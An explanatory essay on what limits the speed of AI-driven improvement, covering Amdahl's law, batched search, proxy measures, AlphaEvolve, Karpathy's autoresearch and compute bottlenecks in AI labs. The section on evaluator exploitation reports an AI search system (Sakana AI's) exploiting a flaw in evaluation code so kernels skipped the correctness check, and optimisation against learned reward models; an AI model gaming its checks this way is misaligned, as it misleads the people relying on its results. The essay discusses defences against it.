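# Fast automated search and slow real-world feedback: what limits the pace of AI-driven improvement

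## The parts of a feedback loop and where the time goes

In a feedback loop, people or machines propose a change, try it, measure the result, and use the result to choose the next change. Software, cars, medicines and computer chips all improve this way. AI systems have begun to run these loops with little human help, most easily where a computer can score each attempt. How much they can speed up improvement elsewhere depends on how long each cycle takes and why.

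The time a feedback loop takes varies widely. Fortune (2026) reported that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy left a coding agent (a language model that writes and runs programs on its own) to improve the training of a small language model. The agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that shortened training. According to the website Garry's List, each experiment trained the model for exactly five minutes and then produced a single score. Only 576 five-minute runs fit into two days back to back, so some of the 700 presumably crashed early or ran in parallel.

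Drug developers wait much longer. AJMC's *Drug Development-to-Reimbursement Timelines Show Little Progress Over a Decade* (2026) covers a study of 519 drugs approved in the United States between 2014 and 2024. The median time from the first test in humans to insurance reimbursement was 9.3 years, and clinical development took the largest share. *Clinical development times for innovative drugs* (Brown, Wobst and colleagues, 2022) measured the time only to approval by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator, and found a median of 8.3 years for 2010 to 2020. The quickest of its 405 drugs took 984 days, long enough for about 283,000 five-minute loops. The gap would remain large however the loops were counted, but this comparison slightly overstates it, because a drug programme contains several loops (finding a dose, then testing whether that dose works), while each of Karpathy's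 experiments was a single loop.

### Where one turn of the loop spends its time

One turn of a feedback loop has five steps: propose a change, build it, wait for the outcome, measure the outcome, and decide what to do next. The *cycle time* is how long one full turn takes. In Karpathy's case, the agent edits the training program, the computer builds the edited version and runs it for five minutes, the program prints a score, and the agent keeps or drops the edit. A drug company proposes a molecule and makes enough of it to dose people. Over months or years, patients recover, relapse, die, or stay the same. Doctors measure these outcomes, and the company and the regulator decide what to do next.

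Faster thinking shortens the proposing and the deciding almost without limit, because both consist mainly of reasoning. It shortens only parts of the building and measuring. A language model can write a program in seconds and read a scan immediately, but a chemical reaction that needs two days still takes two days, and the patient still has to lie in the scanner. Faster thinking does not shorten the wait for the outcome at all, since the growth of a tumour, for example, does not speed up.

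*Waiting time* is the part of the cycle time that faster thinking does not shorten. It includes both the two days in the flask and the months of watching patients.

Waiting time can also come from non-physical steps such as human review. If a rule or prudence requires a person to approve each change, the time that person takes to read and deliberate limits the pace, however fast the AI system works. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) models this kind of AI-assisted work, in which AI agents take over the routine subtasks while the novel part of the task, which needs human judgement, stays serial. Its simulations illustrate the model but do not test it against real workplaces. AI research also has delays. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad review of evidence on AI capabilities and risks, lists among the field's bottlenecks the long time it takes to learn whether an algorithmic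 change improved a model.

In chip design, speeding up one step doesn't necessarily speed up the whole feedback loop. *Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026) describes an engineer who asks an AI assistant to remove a timing bottleneck from a circuit. Within minutes the assistant returns new design code that passes the old tests. But the change may have altered how the circuit behaves on reset, or moved the bottleneck somewhere else, so it has to be checked before anyone can accept it. Wang distinguishes the time needed to make a candidate, to establish that it is acceptable, and to manufacture or observe something physical. These periods can overlap, but making candidates faster does little to shorten the other two.

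### What a faster thinker gains

A short formula gives the size of the effect. Let w be the share of the cycle that is waiting time, and suppose that everything else becomes s times faster. A cycle that used to take 1 unit of time now takes w for the waiting plus (1 − w)/s for the rest, so the loop as a whole speeds up by

speed-up = 1 / (w + (1 − w)/s).

This is Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967 about computers with many processors. Part of any program must run in sequence, and extra processors don't speed up that part.

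If a loop takes 100 days and 60 of them are spent waiting, making the thinking 100 times faster cuts the other 40 days to less than ten hours. The cycle still takes 60.4 days, so the loop runs only about 1.7 times as fast. If waiting makes up only 1% of the cycle, the same change makes the loop about 50 times as fast. However fast the thinking gets, the speed-up can't exceed 1/w, where w is the fraction of the original cycle spent waiting.

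| Waiting share of the cycle (w) | Rest 10 times faster | Rest 100 times faster | Rest takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 60% | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 90% | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

In the bottom two rows, how well the AI system thinks hardly matters. Wang calculates that in a design loop of this kind, generating candidates 20 times faster speeds up the whole loop only 1.235 times. The most that faster generation could achieve is 1.25 times, which implies that generation took a fifth of the original cycle. The same arithmetic helps readers avoid being misled by vendors' figures. Synopsys, which sells chip-design software, reported a speed-up of up to 50 times in one selected workflow, and Wang cautions that such a figure does not measure an equal cut in the time to deliver a chip. If the accelerated work had filled a fifth of the cycle (an assumption,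 for illustration), speeding it up 50 times would make the whole cycle 1.24 times faster.

Waiting time can sometimes shrink as well, by other means than thought: a faster instrument, say, or a shorter queue at the factory. *One Mean Can't Rule Them All* (2026) derives the form of the law that covers this, in which every part of the process has its own share of the original time and its own speed-up:

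speed-up = 1 / (w₁/s₁ + w₂/s₂ + …).

With thinking already 100 times faster, the 100-day loop takes 60.4 days, and 60 of those are spent waiting. Halving the wait would shorten the cycle to 30.4 days and raise the overall speed-up from 1.7 to 3.3. Making thinking another 100 times faster instead would save less than ten hours.

The formula's assumptions can fail in real loops, making its estimate too high or too low. It assumes the wait is fixed, but generating many proposals can lengthen it. If a laboratory can test 100 candidates a week and an AI system proposes 1,000, the backlog grows by 900 every week unless somebody discards most of them untested. Wang makes this point about chip design, where an agent can produce more variants than the checking tools and engineers can inspect, so the number of candidates rises while the number of accepted changes falls.

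The formula may also understate progress, because it counts turns of the loop and not how much each turn achieves. A team that thinks faster may choose better experiments and so need fewer of them. It may also put more into each turn. As John Gustafson replied to Amdahl in 1988, people given a bigger computer tend to take on a bigger problem instead of finishing the old one sooner. *The Novelty Bottleneck* accepts this argument for routine work, where more agents can get through more tasks in the same time, but not for novel work. So 1/w limits the number of turns, but not necessarily progress. Narayanan argues in *AI as Normal Technology* that the outside world limits the speed of innovation as a whole. That is a separate dispute, as is how delay slows improvements that build on one another.

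### Rounds and parallel tests

The obvious way to reduce time spent waiting for results is to run many tests at once. One turn of the loop is a *round*, and tests that run side by side within a round are *parallel tests*. Parallel tests share a single wait, but the experimenter has to choose them all before any result comes in, so can't use the results of one to choose another.

A simple search makes the trade exact. Suppose an engineer has 1,024 settings in order, from mildest to harshest, and a part survives every setting up to some threshold and fails beyond it. With one test per round, the engineer tries the middle setting, learns which half holds the threshold, and repeats. Ten rounds are enough, since halving 1,024 ten times leaves one. With k tests per round, evenly spaced, the results split the remaining range into k + 1 parts and show which part holds the threshold. Finding one setting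 among N then takes log N / log(k + 1) rounds, rounded up to a whole number. If each round costs twelve weeks, the choices look like this:

| Tests per round | Rounds | Total tests | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 120 weeks |
| 3 | 5 | 15 | 60 weeks |
| 31 | 2 | 62 | 24 weeks |
| 1,023 | 1 | 1,023 | 12 weeks |

At first, adding five tests halves the duration, but going from two rounds to one takes 961 more tests to save twelve weeks. In general, halving the number of rounds means squaring the number of parts that each round must tell apart. *Searching, Sorting, and Cake Cutting in Rounds* (Brânzei, Paparas and Recker, 2020) proves that any method of searching an ordered list of n items in r rounds needs on the order of r × n^(1/r) queries. For 1,024 items and two rounds, that is 2 × 32 = 64, close to the 62 in the table.

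Results from drug screening are less tidy but more encouraging. Jiang, Malkomes and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient nonmyopic active search with applications in drug and materials discovery*, simulated the search for active compounds in ten datasets, each with 100,000 compounds presumed inactive and a small number known to be active. Each search could test 500 compounds. When compounds were tested one at a time, so that every result informed the next choice, the best method found 295 active compounds on average. When they were tested in five rounds of 100, it found about 264. Cutting the number of rounds from 500 to 5 therefore reduced the number of active compounds found by 11%, a loss most people who have to wait for laboratory results would accept.

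How the searcher picks each batch matters a good deal. A greedy method, which always tests the compounds that seem most likely to be active, fell from 270 to 208 over the same change. The better method plans ahead by estimating how much each batch would reveal about the compounds still untested. This planning is computation, so faster computation helps even when the wait for results stays the same. However, the experiment only looked up known answers in a database, and real assays add errors and failures.

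Jiang and colleagues also proved that the loss can be far worse. They constructed searches in which many active items lie at the end of a branching path, and each result shows which branch to take next. A searcher who tests one item at a time can follow the path directly, but one who must choose a whole batch at once wastes most of it on wrong branches. This disadvantage grows roughly in proportion to the size of the batch.

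Computer scientists call the purest version of this pointer chasing. Each cell of a list holds the address of the next cell to read, so a searcher must read one cell before knowing where to look next. *An Exact Rounds-versus-Queries Trade-off for Pointer Chasing, Machine-Checked in Lean 4* (2025) recounts a result by Canonne and Gur for chains that are short relative to the list. A searcher with enough rounds needs only one query per step, but with one round fewer needs nearly as many queries as there are cells in the list. Balkanski and Singer (2018), in *Parallelization does not Accelerate Convex Optimization*, found something similar for a standard optimisation problem, finding the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface with sharp creases in many dimensions. They built surfaces on which each round reveals only one more block of the answer. Over a wide range of round counts, even a very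 large number of parallel queries makes progress no faster than one query per round. They acknowledge that Nemirovski proved a closely related result in 1994. These are worst cases, and the same paper points to another family of problems in which parallel queries cut the number of rounds from roughly the size of the problem to its logarithm.

Which of these outcomes occurs depends on how much the last answer affects what is worth asking next. When screening a library of compounds, it matters only slightly. Debugging a complicated machine is probably much closer to pointer chasing, since one fault often hides the next, and a thousand copies tested in parallel would all stop at the same fault.

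### Quick measures in place of slow ones

The remaining way to get more rounds is to measure a substitute that is available sooner than the real outcome. Three kinds of substitute matter most.

An *automated evaluator* is a program that scores an attempt without human judgement or a physical trial, such as a set of software tests or a checker that verifies each line of a mathematical proof. A *proxy measure* is a quick measurement used in place of the outcome that matters, such as the shrinkage of a tumour in place of the patient's survival. A *simulator* is software that imitates a physical or social system so that people can try changes without touching the real one. The categories overlap. Karpathy's five-minute score came from an automated evaluator, and it was also a proxy for whether the same changes would help larger models. It was a good proxy in that case, since Fortune reports that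 the 20 changes together sped up the training of a somewhat larger model by 11%.

Some automated evaluators are more trustworthy than others. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers on AI systems that take part in their own improvement. It defines an evaluator more broadly, as anything that turns a candidate into a signal of quality, including human raters, and it ranks the automatic signals. Proof checkers rank highest because they never accept a false proof. Software tests come next; they are reliable, but a program can pass them all and still be wrong. AI models trained or prompted to act as judges rank below these, and a model's own confidence in its answer ranks last. As Chen, Wang and Qu read the literature, systems improve themselves most convincingly where the signal is strongest, but they present this as a pattern, not a measured law.

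A simulator has the same sort of limits as a software test. Wang notes that a passing circuit simulation shows how the design behaves in the cases that were run, but not in others. The makers of a traffic or cell simulator may also have misunderstood the system they are simulating.

A quick measure allows more rounds of improvement but risks optimising the wrong thing. If the real outcome takes five years to measure and a proxy takes three months, the proxy allows twenty rounds instead of one. But each round selects whatever scores well on the proxy, and a candidate can score well because it is good or because the proxy errs in its favour. Suppose the candidates' true quality and the proxy's errors are independent, follow bell curves, and vary by the same amount. Then, on average, only half of the winner's apparent lead is real, however many candidates there are.

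In a more serious case, the search finds candidates that score well because of the proxy's mistakes, and further searching makes the results worse. Chen and colleagues cite work by Gao and colleagues on learned reward models, which are AI models trained to predict what people will prefer. As a system optimises harder for such a model's score, true quality rises and then falls, while the score keeps improving.

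The usual remedy is to run many rounds on the quick measure and occasionally check against a more reliable one. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI models revised their own answers for ten rounds with no outside check, and the amount of new information in each revision fell by 55%. When a single verification step was added at the third round, the revisions began adding new information again. No one knows how rare the checks can be before a loop goes wrong, and the answer surely differs by field.

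Drug regulation has a formal version of this arrangement. Under accelerated approval, the FDA can approve a drug for a serious illness based on a proxy measure, and the company must then confirm the benefit. Brown and colleagues estimated that accelerated approval was associated with about three years less clinical development (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 4.5 years). Some of that difference may come from the kind of drug that qualifies rather than from the proxy. Osimertinib, the lung cancer drug that took 984 days, received accelerated approval in November 2015 and full approval in March 2017. Blinatumomab received full approval more than two and a half years after its accelerated approval.

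## Program search scored by computer: AlphaEvolve and autoresearch

When a computer can score each attempt, almost all of the cycle is computation, so the loop can run hundreds of times while a laboratory waits for one culture to grow. In both AlphaEvolve and autoresearch, a language model rewrites a program and an automated evaluator determines whether the new version is better. Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025 and has since applied it to mathematics and to Google's own computing. Karpathy's autoresearch, the program behind the 700 experiments described earlier, followed in March 2026.

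### How AlphaEvolve searches

An AlphaEvolve user supplies a starting program and an evaluator. The starting program has to run but can be very crude, and the user marks which parts of it may change (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). The evaluator is a function that runs a program and returns one or more numbers, where higher is better. If the task is to find the largest network with some property, the evaluator runs the program to get a network, checks that it has the property, and returns the network's size.

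AlphaEvolve stores a population of programs with their scores. On each turn it picks one program to improve and a few others as inspiration, and puts them all into a prompt. A language model replies with edits, each giving a passage of code and its replacement. AlphaEvolve applies the edits, runs the new program through the evaluator, and stores it with its score. The 2025 version used two Google models. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is quick, supplied most of the ideas, and the more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro supplied occasional better ones.

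Most edits are bad, so testing each one fully would waste computing time. AlphaEvolve can therefore test programs in a cascade, running a harder test only on programs that did well on the easier ones. Suppose the first test takes one minute, the full test takes ten hours, and 95% of candidates fail the first. Testing 1,000 candidates then takes about 520 hours of computing instead of 10,000. However, the cascade also discards any program that does badly on small cases but would have done well on large ones.

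AlphaEvolve's selection method borrows from two older techniques to keep the population from filling with near-copies of the highest-scoring program, which would soon happen if it always chose that program to improve. One technique, MAP-Elites, sorts programs by type and keeps the best of each. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) gives program length and code complexity as examples of what can define a type. The other technique divides the population into "islands" that evolve largely apart. A program that is only tenth best overall can therefore survive, and its ideas can be used in later programs.

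Novikov and colleagues tested how much these parts matter by switching them off one at a time. When the model was given only the original program on every turn, with no stored population, results were markedly worse on both mathematical tasks they tried. Using only a small language model also worsened results on the one task where they tested it.

Better language models also let the evaluator be slower. FunSearch, Google DeepMind's earlier system, needed millions of model outputs, so each evaluation had to finish within 20 minutes on one processor. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands, and Novikov and colleagues consider about 100 hours of computing per candidate feasible. That works only if many machines can share each evaluation, because later edits build on earlier ones. One of the programs behind AlphaEvolve's matrix results took 15 successive edits. At 100 hours each, evaluating them in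 sequence would take about two months on one machine, but 15 hours on 100 machines.

### What AlphaEvolve has found

AlphaEvolve's best-known result concerns matrix multiplication, an operation on grids of numbers that makes up much of the work in training AI models. The textbook method for multiplying two 4 × 4 grids takes 64 multiplications of individual numbers. Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49. AlphaEvolve rewrote a search program, which then found a method that takes 48 and works for complex numbers, the first improvement in that setting in 56 years. In all, AlphaEvolve improved on the best known methods for 14 matrix sizes.

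Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. Some of the gains are small. In 11 dimensions, for example, AlphaEvolve found a way for 593 spheres to touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping, up from the previous record of 592. Many of the matched records may already be the best possible, so matching one is not necessarily a failure.

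AlphaEvolve's engineering results had to work in practice. Google's data centres assign each incoming job to a machine, and a machine that has run out of memory may still have idle processors that no job can use. AlphaEvolve searched for a better rule for ranking the available machines, scoring each candidate with a simulator built from records of past workloads. Google's engineers tested the winning rule, which is a few lines long, on recent workloads that had not been used in the search, then installed it across all the data centres. Later measurements agreed with the simulator and showed that the rule recovers, on average, 0.7% of the company's computing capacity.

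In another task, AlphaEvolve looked for a better way to divide a large matrix multiplication into blocks for one important *kernel*, a small program that carries out one basic operation on a chip. The evaluator timed each attempt on Google's own AI chips. The result made the kernel 23% faster on average and cut the training time of Gemini, Google's family of language models, by 1%. By Amdahl's law, this implies that the kernel took up only about a twentieth of training time, so even an instantaneous kernel would have saved only about 5%. Novikov and colleagues write that the search took days and replaced several months of engineering. Google DeepMind's public announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), gives the engineering time as "weeks" instead.

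A year later, Google DeepMind published a longer list of results in *AlphaEvolve* (2026). It reported that the system took two days, rather than months, to find better rules for choosing which data to keep in fast memory. The system also cut by 20% the extra writing that Google's Spanner database does for each request, and it improved a program that corrects DNA sequencing errors, which reduced errors in detecting genetic variants by 30%. The company chose these cases and did not say how many attempts failed, so they show that AlphaEvolve can succeed on varied tasks but not how often it does.

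There is some outside evidence that the method works without Google's models. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents a similar open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. The comparison used Google's reported figures, not new runs with equal computing budgets.

Google made AlphaEvolve available to all its cloud customers in July 2026 (Beyer, 2026, *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems*). The service provides the language models, the stored population and the software that builds the prompts, according to Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent*. The evaluator's design depends on the customer's business.

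Designing an evaluator can take far longer than the search. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve in mathematics, describes experts who spent many months discovering which constraints and scoring rules led it to valid solutions. In its 2025 announcement, Google DeepMind said that most of the mathematical experiments took "a matter of hours" to set up. These accounts can both be right, since a first evaluator may take an afternoon to write and its faults may appear only once the search has run. The fast search then becomes part of a slower loop in which a person reads the results, sees what the score left out, and rewrites the evaluator.

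### Karpathy's autoresearch

Autoresearch is a much smaller system. Its agent edits about 630 lines of code that train a small language model. The agent follows instructions in a plain text file on what to explore, what to leave alone and when to stop. After each five-minute run, the evaluator measures how well the model predicts text it did not train on. Garry's List reports about 12 experiments an hour, or roughly 100 a night.

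Unlike AlphaEvolve, which keeps a population of programs, autoresearch keeps only one current version, so it loses any edit that would help only in combination with a later one. Kahn (2026), in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, reports that Karpathy wants future versions to have many agents exploring different directions at once, like a community of researchers.

The two-day run used a 12-layer version of nanochat, Karpathy's small language model. The agent kept about 3% of its edits, and Karpathy then applied those to a larger, 24-layer model. gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026) reports that the time needed to train the larger model to the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80, the 11% gain mentioned earlier. A later round brought the time down to 1.65 hours, according to the software company Apidog, for a total cut of 18%.

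At the end of January 2026, the same nanochat training took 3.04 hours, according to Karpathy (quoted in Willison, 2026). Other changes then removed about an hour before autoresearch removed another 22 minutes. The 22 minutes were probably harder to find, since Karpathy had already tuned the code carefully.

Searching on the small model made the experiment practical. 700 runs of five minutes each need at most 58 hours of computing, while the same runs on the larger model, at two hours each, would have needed 58 days. The larger model then tested whether the gains in the quick score held up, because it was a different size and had to reach a set level of skill on a different test. The rules of the nanochat leaderboard, which Mintlify hosts, similarly require a change to be principled enough to work across model depths.

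But the larger model is still tiny by industry standards. Karpathy expects AI laboratories to run the same kind of search on small models and try the best ideas on larger ones, though he concedes that this is "a lot more complex at scale". In *Auto-research*, adlrocha points out that the five-minute limit also makes the results specific to one machine. An edit that suits a particular graphics chip scores well because the model gets through more training in five minutes, but it may do nothing on another chip.

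Some critics told Karpathy that he had rediscovered AutoML, a family of methods that Google, Microsoft and others have used for years to tune AI models automatically. Karpathy replied that the older methods were far weaker because his agent can write any code, learn from earlier experiments and search the internet. Kahn reports no direct comparison of the two. Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, said that autoresearch improved one of his company's models by 19% after 37 experiments overnight, but this too is a single self-reported case.

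METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, classes the gains from both AlphaEvolve and autoresearch as anecdotes. It suggests studying public contests in which people have improved the same program over a long period to learn how much agents speed up AI research. The history of such a contest shows how quickly people made progress without agents, which an isolated success does not.

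### Which tasks suit this kind of search

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei notes that some answers, such as the solution to a sudoku, are much easier to check than to find. He argues that AI can learn a task more easily the better the task meets five conditions: people agree on what a good solution is, checking takes seconds, many solutions can be checked at once, the check tracks true quality closely, and the check can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them.

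Wei's example of a task that meets all five conditions is finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 hexagons of side 1, one of the problems AlphaEvolve worked on. His example of a task that is slow to check is a hypothetical diet of only bison and broccoli. The table applies the five conditions to both.

| Condition | Packing 11 hexagons | Testing a new diet |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | The smaller outer hexagon wins | People may disagree on how to weigh body weight, heart disease and lifespan |
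| Quick | A computer checks a packing almost at once | Health effects take years to appear |
| Scalable | More computers check more packings | Every trial needs its own volunteers |
| Low-noise | The only error is rounding, which exact arithmetic removes | Volunteers differ in health and stray from the diet |
| Graded | Side length ranks any two packings | Results can rank diets, if the trials are large enough |

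Speed is the worst problem for the diet. More money could pay for more volunteers and better supervision, but a chain of 15 successive improvements, with a three-year trial after each, would take 45 years. Karpathy has a similar list, which Willison (2025) quotes, and it adds the condition that the environment must be resettable, so that each attempt can start afresh. Wei's list leaves this out. The diet doesn't meet this condition, because a volunteer who has eaten bison for three years can't be returned to the start the way a computer can exactly restore yesterday's version of a program.

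Wei's last condition is easy to overlook. Checking a guess at a good cipher's secret key takes a fraction of a second, and nobody disputes the result. But an almost correct guess scores the same as a completely wrong one, so the search can't use the scores to get closer to the key.

Tasks can also meet these conditions to different degrees. Each check takes five minutes in autoresearch and sometimes hours in AlphaEvolve, well beyond Wei's few seconds. People can also make a task fit better by preparing for it. Wei's example is writing thorough tests for a programming problem, which makes any solution quick to check. Google's engineers similarly built a simulator for job scheduling from past workloads. They could not have tried thousands of rules on live data centres, but they had years of records to build the simulator from, and no comparable record exists for a new diet.

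Wei goes further and predicts that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify. His main evidence is that AI systems have beaten most of the benchmarks researchers have proposed. But, as he notes, benchmarks that fail the first four conditions rarely become popular, so this record contains few hard-to-check tasks for comparison. It supports the claim that AI tends to solve checkable tasks, but provides much less evidence about how quickly tasks get harder as the conditions weaken.

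### How search exploits its evaluator

An evaluator that correctly scores every program its designer anticipated can still mis-score unusual ones, and a long search produces many of those. Suppose one edit in a thousand gets a high score by triggering a bug in the evaluator. An engineer who tries 20 edits has a 2% chance of hitting the bug, while a search that tries 3,000 has a 95% chance. A program that triggers the bug then ranks near the top, so the system shows it to the language model as an example to build on.

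This happened to Sakana AI, a Japanese company, in February 2025. It announced a system that combined language models with evolutionary search to write kernels for Nvidia's chips, and claimed that some ran 10 to 100 times faster than standard versions. When outside users tested the code, some of the gains disappeared. Sakana then acknowledged that the system had found a flaw in how the evaluation code handled memory, which let some kernels avoid the correctness check, so they could appear fast without doing the required work. Similar failures occur when AI models grade their own output, and Chen and colleagues list this as a recurring problem in systems that train on rewards they give themselves.

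The standard defence is a *held-out test*, a set of cases kept out of the search and used only to judge the result. For the Gemini kernel, Google's engineers collected the matrix sizes that users needed, ran the search on half of them, and kept the other half for testing. A rule that fit only the first half would have done badly on the second.

Held-out tests catch this kind of overfitting but can miss a broken evaluator. Sakana's flaw was in the evaluation code, so it would also have affected fresh inputs run through that code. A safer approach is to give the search fewer ways to score well without solving the problem. AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule only ranks machines that Google's software has already confirmed can run the job, so a bad rule can waste capacity but can't send a job to a machine that is too small. In the matrix work, the evaluator rounded every number in a proposed method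 to the nearest whole or half number before checking it, so a method that was only approximately right could not pass.

A held-out test also becomes less reliable with repeated use. Autoresearch compares every edit on the same validation text, so some edits will score better by luck. If luck made 2% of useless edits look like improvements (an assumed figure), 700 attempts would produce about 14 false successes, close to the 20 edits the agent kept. The gain on the larger model shows that at least some of those 20 edits helped, but not that all of them did.

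Overfitting is harmless in an open mathematical problem. The program that found the 593 spheres doesn't need to work on anything else, as long as the spheres really fit. Wei describes this as a setting where the training set and the test set are the same. Software that other people will run needs more careful checking. AlphaEvolve sped up a kernel for attention, a central operation in language models, by 32%. The evaluator compared each version with the original on random inputs. Human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for every possible input, which random tests could not establish.

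## AI laboratories improving their own models

AlphaEvolve and autoresearch improve programs, and a computer can score each new version within minutes or hours. An AI laboratory trying to build a better model has to train it before scoring it. Training a leading model takes so long that laboratories learn mostly from shorter feedback loops within the long cycle of training and scoring.

In the innermost loop, a researcher or an agent changes the training program and runs tests to see whether the new version works at all, usually within minutes. In the next loop out, the laboratory trains one small model with the change and one without it, and compares them. These runs take hours or days. The outermost loop is the full training run, which takes weeks or months and occupies thousands of chips. As a rough illustration, if a code check takes ten minutes, a small run one day and a full run two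 months, a laboratory working through them one after another could complete about 50,000 checks, 365 small runs or six full runs in a year.

Laboratories don't always wait for one full training run to end before starting the next. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, finished training three unreleased models in about four months of 2026, according to The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* One run ended in July, one in August or September, and one in September or October. These end dates aren't enough to work out how long each run took. If the runs overlapped, the later models gained less from the earlier ones, because their designers had to make many choices before the earlier results came in.

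A full run is also a poor way to find out which changes helped. Suppose a laboratory puts 20 changes into a new model, and each has a 90% chance of working at full size as it did in small runs. On average two will fail, but the finished model shows only the combined effect of all 20. To find the failures directly, the laboratory would have to train the model 20 more times, leaving out one change each time. That would be too expensive, so it has to sort good ideas from bad in the small runs.

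### Small runs as proxies for large ones

A small training run is a good proxy for a large one when a change helps models of every size by about the same proportion. For example, the edits Karpathy's agent made to a 12-layer model also sped up the training of a 24-layer one. But some changes help more as models grow, and small runs undervalue them.

Suppose an old training recipe cuts a model's error by 10% each time the laboratory uses ten times as much compute (computing power). A new recipe starts with 5% more error but cuts it by 12% each time. The new recipe looks worse in small runs and better in large ones:

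| Training compute (smallest run = 1) | New recipe's error compared with the old |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% higher |
| 10 | 2.7% higher |
| 100 | 0.4% higher |
| 1,000 | 1.8% lower |
| 10,000 | 4.0% lower |

A laboratory that tested only the smallest size would throw away the better recipe. Laboratories usually guard against this by testing several sizes and extending the trend. Here the three smallest runs of each recipe together use about 1% of the compute of the largest run, and the shrinking gap points to the right choice. However, the laboratory must assume that the trend continues well past the sizes it tested. It also needs precise measurements, since chance differences of three percentage points between runs could hide the trend entirely.

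Some gains don't appear in small runs at all. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success, so a model that never succeeds has nothing to learn from. Given 500 attempts, a model that solves a task once in 100 tries will almost certainly succeed at least once, while a model that solves it once in a million tries almost certainly won't. A new method for teaching hard tasks could therefore work very well on a large model and do nothing for a small one. Researchers can test the method on a small model with easier tasks, but then both the model and the tasks differ from the ones the method is meant for.

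How often this happens affects how far AI can speed up its own development. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reviews the evidence on a software intelligence explosion, meaning rapid, accelerating AI progress from better software alone. Nobody knows whether experiments need proportionally more compute as the largest training runs grow. If they do, the limited data suggest that such an explosion is impossible.

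Suppose a laboratory has enough compute for 300 experiments, each using 1% as much as its largest training run. If the largest run grows tenfold and experiments must grow with it, the same compute is enough for only 30 experiments, rather than the 300 it could still run if their size stayed the same.

### Whether labour can replace experimental compute

*Experimental compute* is the compute a laboratory spends on trying out ideas, as opposed to training its final models or serving customers. AI can increase the labour available for thinking up ideas and writing code much faster than anyone can build chips. The dispute is over how much the extra labour achieves if experimental compute doesn't grow with it.

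Economists describe this with the *elasticity of substitution*, written σ, which measures how easily one input can stand in for another. A common formula for the research that labour L and compute C produce together is

R = (½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ), where σ = 1/(1 − ρ).

L, C and R are measured relative to today, so each starts at 1. The halves mean that labour and compute start out equally important. When σ is 1, the formula becomes the square root of L × C. In the table, only labour increases and compute stays fixed.

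| Elasticity (σ) | Labour × 10 | Labour × 100 | Labour × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (substitutes) | 4.3 | 30 | 266 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.5 (complements) | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.00 |

If labour and compute are substitutes, adding labour continues to speed up research even without new chips. If they are complements, each is useful only with enough of the other, so adding labour alone soon stops helping. The bottom row applies Amdahl's law to a cycle in which half the time is spent waiting for access to chips.

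*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute and labour are substitutes in the paper's baseline version of the formula, but complements in a second version that accounts for the growing size of the leading models.

The two versions differ in what they count as an increase in experimental compute. If a laboratory has ten times as many chips as before, the baseline version counts ten times as much compute. The pessimistic version counts no increase if the leading models have also become ten times larger, because the laboratory can run no more experiments at full scale. Raw compute is the better measure if small runs are good proxies for full-scale ones, and in that case labour can replace a good deal of it. Otherwise, the pessimistic version is closer to the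 truth. Data from four companies over eleven years can't easily settle this, especially as the companies were adding researchers and chips at the same time.

Later theoretical work mostly leaves open whether experimental compute will limit the pace of improvement. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists it as one of several possible bottlenecks, alongside human labour, data and the compute needed to run AI researchers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models when AI labour can replace human labour and explicitly excludes the case in which experimental compute prevents an explosion. Ho and Whitfill (2025), cited in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, give a more optimistic estimate. Using past progress in three subfields of AI research, they estimated the ratio between the growth of research labour and the rate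 at which new ideas get harder to find. This ratio must exceed 1 for progress to keep accelerating, and their central estimates were between 1.2 and 1.9. A ratio above 1 doesn't help much, however, if the extra labour has to wait for chips.

Better researchers can also waste less compute. They can catch a bug before a long run starts, stop a failing run early, or choose a single experiment that settles a question. None of the formulas above gives the share of a laboratory's compute that this could save. If half of it now goes to runs that a more careful team would have skipped, better judgement would have the same effect as doubling the number of chips, but that gain could be made only once.

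### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence about how fast a leading laboratory is improving comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and included about 15 interviews. The staff saw internal data on training compute, staff numbers, AI use and the benchmark scores of unreleased models. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

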